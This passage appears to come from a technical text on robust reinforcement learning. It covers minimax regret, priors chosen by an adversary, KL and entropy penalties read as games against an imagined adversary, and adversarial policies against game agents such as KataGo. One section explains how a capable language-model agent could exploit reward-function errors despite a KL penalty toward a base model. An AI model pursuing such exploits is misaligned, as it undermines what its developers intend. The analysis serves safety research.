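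Each regret-based method that relied on the practical estimator also failed when the share of distinguishing mazes in training fell below some threshold. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one, so the adversary could not produce any if training contained none. When the researchers allowed changes that moved the cheese anywhere or altered the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the share started at zero. The method therefore needs an adversary that can reach the situations that matter and a reward function that is correct in them. Some agents also handled certain cheese positions badly despite succeeding elsewhere.

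The size of the advantage depends partly on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to encourage the proxy goal. With a single copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust, including domain randomisation. Regret-based training also took longer in the two cheese environments, roughly 80 minutes per run instead of 40. But extra training alone does not explain the difference. In Cheese on a Dish with very rare distinguishing mazes, domain randomisation performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

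The same experiments show how unsolvable environments can harm maximin training. When the adversary looked for mazes with low return instead of high regret, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection in Cheese in the Corner for most training distributions, although only about 18% of the ordinary non-distinguishing mazes were unsolvable. The resulting agents did badly even on mazes with the cheese in the corner, probably because they had seldom earned any reward to learn from.

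### An adversary that chooses the prior

A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and picks the policy with the highest expected return under that prior. For any prior, some deterministic policy is optimal, though it may need memory. Choosing the prior is difficult. In minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning, an adversary chooses it to maximize the agent's expected regret, and the agent looks for a policy that keeps this regret low.

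Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this game has a value when there are finitely many environments and a fixed number of steps. Expected regret is linear in the prior and in the agent's probabilities over deterministic policies, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. For any fixed policy, the worst prior can put all its weight on one environment, so the lowest worst-case regret is the same whether the worst case is taken over priors or over single environments.

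This holds when regret compares the agent with one that knows the environment. If it compares the agent with one that knows only the prior, the game generally has no value. In the route game, a robot that learned the prior before choosing could match that agent and have no regret, but a robot that had to choose first could not guarantee regret below 24/7, because the adversary could respond with a prior that made one disturbance certain.

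The worst prior for the route game puts probability 4/7 on a disturbance of A, which again leaves the robot indifferent between its routes. The prior alone therefore doesn't determine how the robot should act. Always taking B is a best response to that prior but has a regret of 8 if the adversary disturbs B. Only the policy that takes A with probability 4/7 keeps the regret at 24/7 for every prior over the two disturbances.

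Kleine Buening and colleagues find the same pattern in a task with two randomly generated MDPs. Two adaptive policies are best responses to the worst prior, and the minimax policy mixes them so that its regret is the same in both MDPs. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis had already noted in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) that there may be no deterministic policy with equal regret across MDPs when the number of steps is fixed. As with reward, regret must be equal only across environments to which the worst prior gives positive probability.

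In the route game, the uniform prior that Laplace's rule would supply makes the robot always take A, which gives a worst-case regret of 6 instead of 3.43. A uniform prior is also not generally the worst one. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior they found was the same for both options and put slightly more weight than a uniform prior on probabilities near 0 and 1. The worst prior changed with the discount factor and the number of options.

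They also compared the minimax policy with the best response to a uniform prior on five sets of 16 randomly generated MDPs, and reported that the minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret. Its worst-case regret could not have been higher, because the minimax policy minimises worst-case regret by definition.

A further experiment is more informative because the minimax policy was only approximate. It covered infinitely many MDPs, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, so the researchers adjusted the policy and the prior together by gradient steps. They tested the policy under six priors, including the uniform prior, the worst prior they had found and one concentrated on a standard test problem. Across all six, they judged it more robust than the best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst prior. Testing six priors cannot establish the worst case over infinitely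 many, and it is not known whether the game has a value in this setting.

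## Entropy and KL penalties as a game against an imagined adversary

In the methods described so far, the designer lists the possible environments and then solves a game. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms instead train the agent on one reward function and subtract a penalty when its policy departs from a reference policy, which may be an earlier version of the agent, a model of human behaviour or a uniform choice among the actions. This penalty has the same effect as an adversary that sees the policy and changes the rewards within certain limits, so the agent is still solving a worst-case problem.

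The most common penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference π₀, it is

KL(π, π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/π₀(a)],

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. In a task with a single decision, the agent maximises

Σₐ π(a)r(a) − (1/β) KL(π, π₀),

where 1/β is the strength of the penalty. A small β keeps the agent close to the reference, and a large β lets it pursue the reward.

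If the reference is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence equals log n minus the policy's entropy. The entropy, −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), measures how random the policy is. Subtracting the penalty is then the same as adding an entropy bonus, apart from the constant (1/β) log n. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, uses this bonus. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes what one can claim about the policy's robustness.

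A penalised agent randomises even when it knows the rewards exactly. The averaging argument for known environments doesn't apply, because the penalty is not linear in the agent's probabilities.

### Turning the penalty into an adversary

Convex duality links penalties to adversaries. At each point, a convex function equals the highest of its tangents. The KL penalty is a convex function of the policy, and each of its tangents has the linear form Σₐ π(a)Δ(a), like an expected reward. Subtracting the penalty is therefore equivalent to letting an adversary choose one of these tangents and subtract its Δ(a) from the agent's rewards, so as to make the expected reward as low as possible.

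Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived this game for a single decision. They started from agents that lack the resources to evaluate every option, and treated the KL penalty as the cost of the planning that moves such an agent away from its prior policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the result to tasks with many steps and to other penalties. In their version, the adversary responds to a policy π by solving

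min over Δ of Σₐ π(a)[r(a) − Δ(a)] + (1/β)[Σₐ π₀(a)e^(βΔ(a)) − 1].

A positive Δ(a) lowers the reward for action a, and a negative one raises it. The last term is a price that the adversary pays to the agent, and it grows exponentially with the size of the reductions. Setting the derivative with respect to each Δ(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a)e^(βΔ(a)), so the adversary's best choice is

Δ(a) = (1/β) log [π(a)/π₀(a)].

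The adversary lowers the rewards of actions that the agent chooses more often than the reference policy does, and raises the rewards of those it chooses less often. These changes lower the agent's expected reward by (1/β) KL(π, π₀), which is exactly the KL penalty. The term that penalizes the adversary for changing the rewards is zero, because π₀(a)e^(βΔ(a)) equals π(a) and the agent's probabilities add up to 1.

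Brekelmans and colleagues use this last fact to replace the price with a fixed limit. The adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

Σₐ π₀(a)e^(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

To check that no permitted change costs the agent more than the penalty, write q(a) for π₀(a)e^(βΔ(a)). The average cost of the change is then

Σₐ π(a)Δ(a) = (1/β) KL(π, π₀) − (1/β) Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/q(a)].

When the q(a) add up to at most 1, the last sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only if q equals π. A policy therefore earns at least its penalised objective under every reward function in the set.

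(Ortega and Lee leave the factor 1/β out of the price. Their adversary's changes differ from these by the same amount for every action, and by nothing at all when β = 1, so the agent's best policy is the same.)

The limit means that the adversary cannot lower an action's reward by more than (1/β) log [1/π₀(a)]. It also means that the adversary cannot lower one reward without raising another, since the average change under the reference policy, Σₐ π₀(a)Δ(a), is never a reduction. As in an s-rectangular set, the adversary makes a single choice that covers all the actions in a state, which is why randomising can help the agent.

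### An example with two actions

Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, the reference is uniform and β = 1. The indifference principle solves the game directly. If the adversary makes both actions worth the same amount c, then Δ(a) = r(a) − c, and putting this into the limit gives

c = (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a)e^(βr(a)) = log [(e + 1)/2] ≈ 0.620.

The adversary subtracts 0.380 from the first reward and adds 0.620 to the second, so both become 0.620. The formula π(a) = π₀(a)e^(βΔ(a)) gives the agent a probability of 0.731 for the first action and 0.269 for the second. At these probabilities, the adversary gains nothing by shifting its changes from one action to the other.

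| Probability of the first action | First reward after the change | Second reward after the change | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.412 | 1.609 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 0.307 | No upper limit | 0.307 |

The two rewards are equal only under the best policy. If the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, that action is still worth more after the adversary's response, so the agent should take it more often. A probability of 0.9 is too high.

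An agent that always takes the first action guarantees only 1 − log 2, or about 0.307. The agent never collects the second reward, so the adversary can raise that reward by any amount without increasing the agent's return, which lets it lower the first reward by almost log 2.

Economists call c the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is worth as much to the agent as the uncertain choice. Ortega and Lee point out that c rises from the average reward under the reference policy when β is close to zero toward the highest reward when β is very large. When β is negative, c is below the average and approaches the lowest reward as β becomes more negative.

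The guarantee depends on both the policy and the adversary's limit. The table below shows how the best policy for each of three values of β performs against the adversaries for all three.

| Best policy for | Probability of the first action | Guarantee in the β = 0.1 set | In the β = 1 set | In the β = 10 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.525 |
| β = 1 | 0.731 | −0.378 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
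| β = 10 | 0.99995 | −5.93 | 0.307 | 0.931 |

Each policy has the best guarantee against its own adversary. A stronger penalty protects the agent from larger changes, but the agent gives up reward if only smaller changes can occur. When β = 10, the adversary can take at most 0.069 from either action, and randomising improves on the best deterministic guarantee by less than 0.00001.

### Path consistency

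In longer tasks, the same game takes place in every state, as in Shapley's recursion. Let V(s) be the best penalised return from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted average of V at the next state. Replacing r with Q in the formula for c gives V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a|s)e^(βQ(s,a)), where π₀(a|s) is the reference's probability of action a in state s. The best policy and the adversary's best response then satisfy

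Q(s, a) − (1/β) log [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] = V(s) for every action a.

This equation is called the path consistency condition. Ofir Nachum and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents by penalising the squared difference between its two sides. Brekelmans and colleagues show that it is also the game's indifference condition, meaning that every action in a state is worth V(s) after the adversary's changes. The change to each action equals its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much more the action is worth than the state.

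The name "indifference principle" makes most sense in an environment without chance events. Adding up the condition along any sequence of actions cancels the values of the intermediate states, so every path from the same state has the same discounted return after the adversary changes the rewards.

For example, suppose the first of the two actions now ends the task, while the second lets the agent choose again, with a discount factor of 0.5. Solving the equations gives V ≈ 0.733, and the agent takes the first action with probability 0.653. The adversary lowers the first reward to 0.733 and raises the second to only 0.366. The second action also leads to another choice, which adds 0.5 × 0.733, so both actions are worth about 0.733.

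Brekelmans and colleagues checked the condition in a small grid world. The agent earned 5 for reaching a pill, lost 1 for stepping into water and earned nothing otherwise. They trained it with three strengths of entropy bonus and a discount factor of 0.99, then calculated the left-hand side of the condition for every state and action. In each state the result was the same for all four directions, confirming that the trained policies were optimal for the penalised task.

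The calculation also shows which reward changes each policy hedges against. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. With the weakest bonus, the policy was almost deterministic and the adversary's changes were small. The experiment does not test whether those changes resemble problems that would occur in practice. The calculation can be used to check whether training has finished, but this requires knowing Q accurately in every state.

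### Changes in the dynamics

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in separate theorems that an entropy bonus can protect against changes in the reward and, under stricter conditions, against changes in the environment's dynamics.

Their first theorem shows that the MaxEnt objective equals the policy's worst-case expected reward over a set of reward functions close to the original, provided that rewards are finite and the policy gives every action positive probability. The adversary has one budget for the whole episode, and how much of it a change uses depends on the states the agent visits. The adversary can therefore make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

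The second theorem concerns an episode of T steps in which all rewards are positive. The designer trains the agent on a different, pessimistic reward,

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state given s and a.

The logarithm makes low rewards matter more, because a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. The second term favours actions whose outcomes are already uncertain, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. If J is the MaxEnt objective with this reward and the original dynamics, the theorem guarantees that the expected reward plus the entropy bonus is at least T·e^J under any dynamics in a certain set. A corollary gives the same lower bound for expected reward alone when the adversary also chooses the rewards from the first theorem's set.

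The proof turns changes in the dynamics into changes in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine write the return under the adversary's dynamics as an average over episodes from the original environment, with extra weight on episodes that the adversary makes more likely. Taking logarithms turns these weights into a term added to the reward at each step. Applying the duality argument to these terms produces the entropy bonus. The result is a lower bound, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the policy that maximizes it may not have the highest worst-case return.

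Eysenbach and Levine also show that, with discrete states and actions, the adversary's budget is at least the policy's expected entropy over the episode. The guarantee for a policy with very little entropy may therefore cover very few changes. They emphasise that robustness requires a fairly large weight on the entropy bonus, and their results on simulated robot tasks are consistent with this.

The second theorem's conditions limit how often a designer can use it. Calculating r̄ requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless the randomness is the same everywhere and that term becomes a constant. The set of dynamics also has an unusual shape. In one of the paper's examples, the next position is a linear function of the present position and action, plus random noise. The adversary can shift the next position, but it must also make the noise more variable. The paper leaves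 open whether MaxEnt RL protects against the sets that engineers normally use, such as all dynamics within a given KL divergence of the original.

### The dispute over the robust set

Eysenbach and Levine conclude that MaxEnt RL is not robust for the reward function it trains on, and that a heavier entropy bonus shrinks the set of covered reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues argue that both conclusions come from leaving out the reference policy.

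The two-action example illustrates the disagreement. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the limit on the adversary becomes Σₐ e^(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1, without the factor of 1/2 from the uniform reference. The best policy is still (0.731, 0.269), but the adversary's best response now adds 0.313 to the first reward and 1.313 to the second. Both rewards become 1.313, which is more than the agent could earn from the original rewards. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, this policy earns 0.731 on average, so the "guarantee" of 1.313 cannot cover the original reward function.

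In this version, the adversary can only add to the rewards. If it adds the same amount to both rewards, that amount must be at least (1/β) log 2, which is 0.693 for an entropy weight of 1 and 6.93 for a weight of 10, so the set appears to shrink as the bonus grows. Subtracting the constant (1/β) log 2 from the objective, as the KL penalty does, moves the whole set down by that amount. The set then contains the original rewards and grows as the penalty gets stronger.

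Both calculations are correct and lead to the same policy. The KL version is more useful to a designer because it includes the case where nothing goes wrong and allows some rewards to fall. But covering more reward functions does not by itself make a policy better. The β = 0.1 policy in the earlier table covers the most, yet against the β = 1 adversary it guarantees 0.524, compared with 0.620 for the β = 1 policy. Eysenbach and Levine similarly warn that an agent that must be robust to everything may end up doing nothing.

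Brekelmans and colleagues compare their work with two other papers from 2021, which reached related results by different methods. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka proved that any convex penalty on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action is equivalent to a worst-case choice of rewards. Their result also covers objectives used for exploration and for imitating another agent. They describe the adversary's changes in terms of the values of states instead of the agent's probabilities, and the two descriptions agree at the optimum.

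Derman, Geist and Mannor instead started from the set of rewards that the designer wants to cover and derived the penalty from it. Their method can also handle uncertain dynamics by adding a second penalty on the values of states. For the KL penalty, their set gives each action a separate limit that depends on the policy. This set leads to the same penalised objective, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that it is smaller than their own. In the two-action example, separate limits would let the first reward fall by at most 0.380 and would require the second to rise by at least 0.620, so the original rewards would again be outside the set.

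### When the real adversary is a different one

A KL penalty protects the agent only against changes within its own limit, and the uncertainty in a real task may have a different shape. In the route game, suppose a designer averages over the two disturbances, so that route A is worth 5 and route B is worth 4, and adds an entropy bonus to make the robot robust. The robot then takes A more than half the time however strong the bonus is, so it never reaches the maximin policy, which takes A with probability 2/7. With β = 1, the robot takes A with probability 0.731 and guarantees only 1.61, which is less than the 2 it could get by always taking B. A stronger bonus moves the robot towards taking each route half the time, which guarantees 3, while the maximin policy guarantees 4.29.

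The designer could fix this by changing the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward function for which MaxEnt RL finds a maximin policy. With an entropy weight of 1, one such function rewards each action with the logarithm of its probability under the maximin policy. In the route game, the rewards are log(2/7) for A and log(5/7) for B. But the designer would have to solve the game first to know these numbers.

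They therefore propose an approximation. It looks for a reward function r* that is low enough for its robust set to include every reward function r′ in the designer's collection, which requires

Σₐ e^(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 for every r′.

Among the reward functions that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the highest MaxEnt objective. The resulting policy is guaranteed to earn at least that much under every r′ in the collection.

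They tested the method on ten problems with a single decision. Each had five actions and five possible reward functions, which they drew at random and shifted to make all rewards positive. They scored each policy by its worst-case reward, as a fraction of the best worst-case reward any policy could achieve. They computed that best value with fictitious play, an algorithm that converges to the solution of a zero-sum game.

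| Method | Average share of the best worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 1 (by assumption) |
| Approximation with MaxEnt RL | 0.91 |
| Uniform random choice | 0.60 |
| Best action when each action gets its lowest reward | 0.56 |

The last method fails because it treats the adversary as if it could choose separately for each action, which leads to a deterministic policy. It did slightly worse than ignoring the rewards. The approximation scored 0.91 using the whole collection of reward functions. Plain MaxEnt RL uses only a single reward function, so the test doesn't show that it would do as well.

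The approximation falls short of 1 because the robust set of r* also contains reward functions outside the collection, and the agent gives up some reward to guard against them. How much it gives up depends on the entropy weight relative to the size of the rewards. In the route game, the method with a weight of 1 takes A with probability 0.117 and guarantees 2.94, slightly less than a fair coin guarantees. With a weight of 10, it takes A with probability 0.299 and guarantees 4.20. As the weight grows further, the policy approaches 2/7. The earlier result that a stronger bonus leads to a fair coin applies when the rewards are fixed, whereas this method calculates new rewards for each weight. A heavy weight makes the boundary of the robust set nearly straight, so the set contains fewer harmful reward functions that the designer didn't intend to include.

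### Disastrous actions and sparse penalties

A KL penalty gives some probability to every action the reference might take. Suppose the two-action agent also has a third action with a reward of −10, and the reference is uniform over all three. With β = 1, the agent takes the third action about once in 82,000 decisions, so the chance of taking it at least once in 100,000 decisions is about 70%. With β = 0.1, the agent takes it 15% of the time and earns −1.04 on average, although it knows the rewards and could earn 1 every time.

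The agent keeps some probability on the third action because the imagined adversary may raise the reward of any action that the agent neglects. If the designer knows that the third action is disastrous, it makes no sense to hedge against the possibility that it is good. The designer can rule the action out by choosing a reference policy that never takes it, which makes the KL penalty for taking it infinite. This only works for actions that the designer can identify in advance.

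Another remedy is a penalty that allows the agent to drop actions. Under a KL penalty, giving an unused action a tiny probability reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate, so it is always worth doing if the reference uses that action. Penalties based on Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, can avoid this. One of them replaces the KL divergence with

½ [Σₐ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1].

The rate of reduction is now finite, so the agent leaves an action out if its reward is too low to be worth the smaller penalty. In the example with three actions and β = 1, the agent takes the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and never takes the disastrous one. However, a strong enough penalty brings the disastrous action back. With β = 0.1, the agent takes it 10% of the time.

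Brekelmans and colleagues work out a case in which the Tsallis penalty leads to a deterministic policy. The rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, the reference is uniform and β = 10. The agent would take the first action about 95% of the time under a KL penalty, but always takes it under the Tsallis penalty. The adversary's best response lowers the first reward to 1.05 and raises the second to 0.95. These modified rewards are not equal, which the indifference principle allows because the agent never takes the second action. The path consistency condition needs an extra term for such actions, which here is 0.10, the difference between the two modified rewards.

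### KL penalties towards a predictive model

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to a base model trained to predict human text. They hope this will prevent the model from exploiting errors in the reward function by behaving in ways people would not. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2025) argues that such a penalty can fail to constrain a capable agent if the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do.

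A careful predictor's uncertainty about what the person will do weakens the KL penalty. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the person adopting a certain plan and sticking to it. If the agent follows the plan, its total KL divergence from the base model is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the plan is. Most of this divergence comes at the beginning. Once the agent has taken a few steps that only someone following the plan would take, the base model assigns the rest of the plan a high probability, so continuing adds almost no divergence.

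The duality result leads to the same conclusion. If we treat the whole plan as a single action with probability 1/1,000 under the reference, the imagined adversary can lower its reward by at most 6.9/β. If the reward function overstates the plan's value by more than this, the penalty does not cover the error. A weak agent might never find a plan with a large reward error and a moderate KL divergence, but a capable one is more likely to. A stronger penalty raises the 6.9/β limit, but it also keeps the agent closer to the base model in everything else it does.

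## Why deterministic policies fail when conditions change

Entropy bonuses are popular partly because policies trained with them often keep working under distribution shift, when conditions change after training. One explanation is that a deterministic policy always responds to a given situation in the same way, so it fails completely once that response stops working.

A deterministic policy can fail when conditions change for at least three reasons. An opponent can learn the agent's fixed response and prepare for it. Training can follow a single route, so that the agent never practises recovering from other positions. The agent may also be unable to tell which environment it is in and keep repeating a wrong guess. Choosing actions at random can help in all three cases, but only the first lacks an easy alternative. In the other two, more varied training can supply the missing practice, and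 memory can let the agent stop repeating its mistakes.

### An opponent that learns the fixed response

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a two-player version of soccer on a four-by-five grid, in which the best policy is stochastic. On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to stand still or move one square, and the moves then happen in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player standing there.

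A defender can win the ball by standing where the attacker wants to go. If the attacker always makes the same choice in a given position, a defender who has learned that choice can block it indefinitely. In one such position, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing randomly between standing still and moving south.

Littman trained four agents for a million steps each. Two used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and ends up always taking the one with the highest estimate. The other two used minimax-Q, which solves a matrix game in each state and can therefore learn a stochastic policy. One agent of each kind trained against a random opponent, and the other trained against another learner of its own kind. Littman then froze the policies and tested each one against a random opponent, a hand-written deterministic opponent, and a challenger trained to beat that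 policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

| Policy | Random opponent | Hand-written opponent | Its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |

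The Q-learner that practised against another Q-learner had the best record against the hand-written opponent. Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a defence that worked perfectly against that opponent. But neither Q-learner could score against its own challenger. The minimax-Q agents also lost to their challengers. An optimal policy would have broken even, so a million steps had not been enough for them to find one.

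These percentages leave out draws, which were common because every step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw. Counting wins and losses over the 100,000 test steps changes the comparison. The Q-learner that practised against another Q-learner lost 1,200 games to its challenger and won none. Its fixed defence was hard to beat, although its fixed attack was useless. The better minimax-Q agent lost about 2,750 games and won 1,650, a net loss of 1,100. The other Q-learner attacked and defended poorly, and lost 5,500 games.

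Minimax-Q also plans for the worst opponent, while Q-learning adapts to the one it meets, so the test alone cannot show that randomness caused the difference in their results. The rules of the game are better evidence, because under them every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

Some later researchers asked why the agents should stop learning before the test. An agent that keeps adapting could drop a habit once an opponent began to exploit it, and might not need a stochastic policy. Littman accepts this point in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* but still considers it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit. The online-learning results also show a limit of continued learning, since an opponent that knows a deterministic learning rule can predict how the agent will adapt.

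### Stochastic policies that lose anyway

A stochastic policy can still be easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked frozen stochastic policies for simulated sports. These victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attackers could observe a victim's actions but not the workings of its network. They trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

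In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time, although it only lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. The researchers then hid the adversary by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position, and the runner won 99% of its games against it. Hiding the normal blocker made the runner do worse, raising the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

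Distribution shift alone does not seem to explain the runner's defeat, although the runner had presumably never met an opponent lying on the floor. Gleave and colleagues tested victims against opponents that moved at random or not at all. Both kinds of opponent won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, so these victims rarely lost to strange behaviour unless it had been optimised to defeat them. In a penalty shoot-out, however, the random and motionless opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

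The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player who falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did. The adversary also performed poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, where the opponent's pose makes up 15 of the victim's observations, compared with 24 for humanoids. This fits the hypothesis that an agent is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes, although the two bodies also differ in other ways.

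Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate in the blocking game from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had, using a different method: it tripped the runner while lying on the ground. A runner trained only against the adversary also lost its ability to play against the normal blocker.

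The victims' randomness could not protect them because the weakness was in how they reacted to certain observations. Small random variations in a runner's movements do not stop it from falling over when it sees an opponent in a strange pose. An agent can use the indifference principle to set the probability of each good option, but the principle does not help if the agent misjudges the value of its options.

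Go programs illustrate this even better, because Go does not require randomness. Players take turns and see the whole board, and Littman points out that in such games some deterministic policy does at least as well as the best stochastic one. Yet in 2023 a group that included Gleave reported an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The adversary plays badly by normal standards, but it lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and captures the ring before KataGo detects the threat. A human amateur learned to beat KataGo the same way.

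In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of this type, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Adding randomness to KataGo's moves would not correct its evaluation of these positions. A program that evaluated them correctly could play deterministically without being vulnerable to this attack.

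### Practice on a single route

A policy can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, once with standard reinforcement learning and once with MaxEnt RL. They used the same program for both but made the entropy bonus a thousand times smaller for the standard policy. The standard policy always pushed the puck along the same route, while the MaxEnt policy used many. When they added an obstacle that was absent from training, the standard policy almost always hit it and the MaxEnt policy often went around it.

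Part of this advantage comes from spreading the risk. Suppose four routes are equally good and an obstacle blocks one of them. A policy that picks a route at random succeeds three times in four, whichever route is blocked. A policy that always takes the same route fails every time if that route is blocked and otherwise always succeeds. If the obstacle is equally likely to block any route, the fixed policy also succeeds three times in four on average, so choosing at random improves the worst case but not the average. Eysenbach and Levine placed their obstacle halfway along the direct line from the puck to the goal, which is close to the worst place for a policy that takes the shortest route.

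The other part of the advantage is that random actions in training keep taking the policy off course, so it has to learn what to do from many positions. In a blog post about these tests, Eysenbach describes this as practising recovery from disturbances. A policy that always follows one route may never learn what to do from positions beside it.

Another test gives better evidence of how policies perform in practice. Eysenbach and Levine knocked the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. A policy cannot avoid this by choosing a different route, so it has to recover. All the policies did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy bonus still did well after larger disturbances. This agrees with their theorems, in which the guarantee for a policy with little entropy may cover very few changes.

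They also trained both kinds of policy to insert a peg into a hole, then used an optimisation algorithm to find the worst new hole position for each policy. Both policies always succeeded if the hole moved by at most 1 cm. When it moved by up to 2 cm, the standard policy almost never succeeded, while the MaxEnt policy succeeded in 95% of trials, according to Eysenbach's post. Neither policy could cope with larger changes.

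The peg result does not show whether the MaxEnt policy succeeded because of its practice during training or because it acted randomly when tested. An episode lasted up to 200 steps and ended as soon as the peg was in the hole. If the agent could not see that the hole had moved, some of the policy's successes may have come from moving the peg around until it went in. An agent with memory could search this way without acting randomly.

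Eysenbach and Levine used a navigation task to test whether adding randomness only after training is enough to handle changed conditions. An agent had to cross a plane while avoiding penalized regions, and they added an L-shaped obstacle after training. The standard policy always ran into the obstacle. Adding random noise to its movements could get it around the obstacle but also pushed it into the penalized regions. The MaxEnt policy had learned to act almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly in the second half of the journey, so it often avoided both.

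### Learning several solutions

An agent that has learned several routes does not have to choose among them at random every time. With four routes and one obstacle, an agent that changes route after a failure needs at most two attempts, and 1.25 on average if the obstacle is equally likely to block any of the routes. An agent that forgets its failures and picks a route at random needs 4/3 attempts on average, but may hit the same obstacle many times.

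Kumar and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2020. Their policy takes an extra input, a label that stays the same throughout an episode. During training, the agent receives a bonus for behaving differently under different labels, but only if its return is close to the best it can achieve, so that it doesn't learn behaviour that is unusual but performs poorly. In a changed environment, the agent tries each label in turn and keeps the one that works best. They reported that simulated walking robots trained this way coped better with obstacles, pushes and motor failures than robots that learned a single solution.

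The method works only if the agent can try more than once. A robot that breaks when it hits the first obstacle doesn't benefit from knowing other routes unless it sees the obstacle in time to avoid it.

Keeping one label for a whole episode also avoids the backtracking that can occur when a policy draws a new action at every step. Suppose a robot stands midway between two doors, three steps from each. If it picks a door at random and walks to it, it needs three steps. If it flips a coin before every step to decide which way to go, it needs nine steps on average because it keeps turning back. With either method, it is equally likely to end up at either door. An entropy bonus that rewards randomness at each step may therefore be an inefficient way to get variety between routes.

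### Repeating a wrong guess

Even a well-trained agent may not know which environment it is in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty makes a task partially observed even if the agent sees the full state. They give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training map perfectly, so standard methods teach it to use the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

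To describe such tasks, Ghosh and colleagues define the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent does not see everything that matters about the state. Training leaves the agent with a set of MDPs that could be the real one, each with some probability given what it has seen. At the start of every episode, the epistemic POMDP draws one of these MDPs and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent sees its state within that MDP but not which MDP it is in. If D is the training experience and R(π, M) is the return of policy π in MDP M, the objective is

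max over π of E[R(π, M) | D].

If the probabilities are right, this is also the policy's expected return after training. Because the objective is an average and there is no adversary, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal, as for any Bayesian agent. An agent that cannot remember earlier results may do better by randomizing its actions.

Eysenbach and Levine's search for a cookie in one of two jars is a small example. Suppose the agent believes that the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. An agent that always looks in the left jar never finds the cookie one time in five. If it instead looks left with probability q each time, without remembering earlier looks, the average number of looks is

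0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q),

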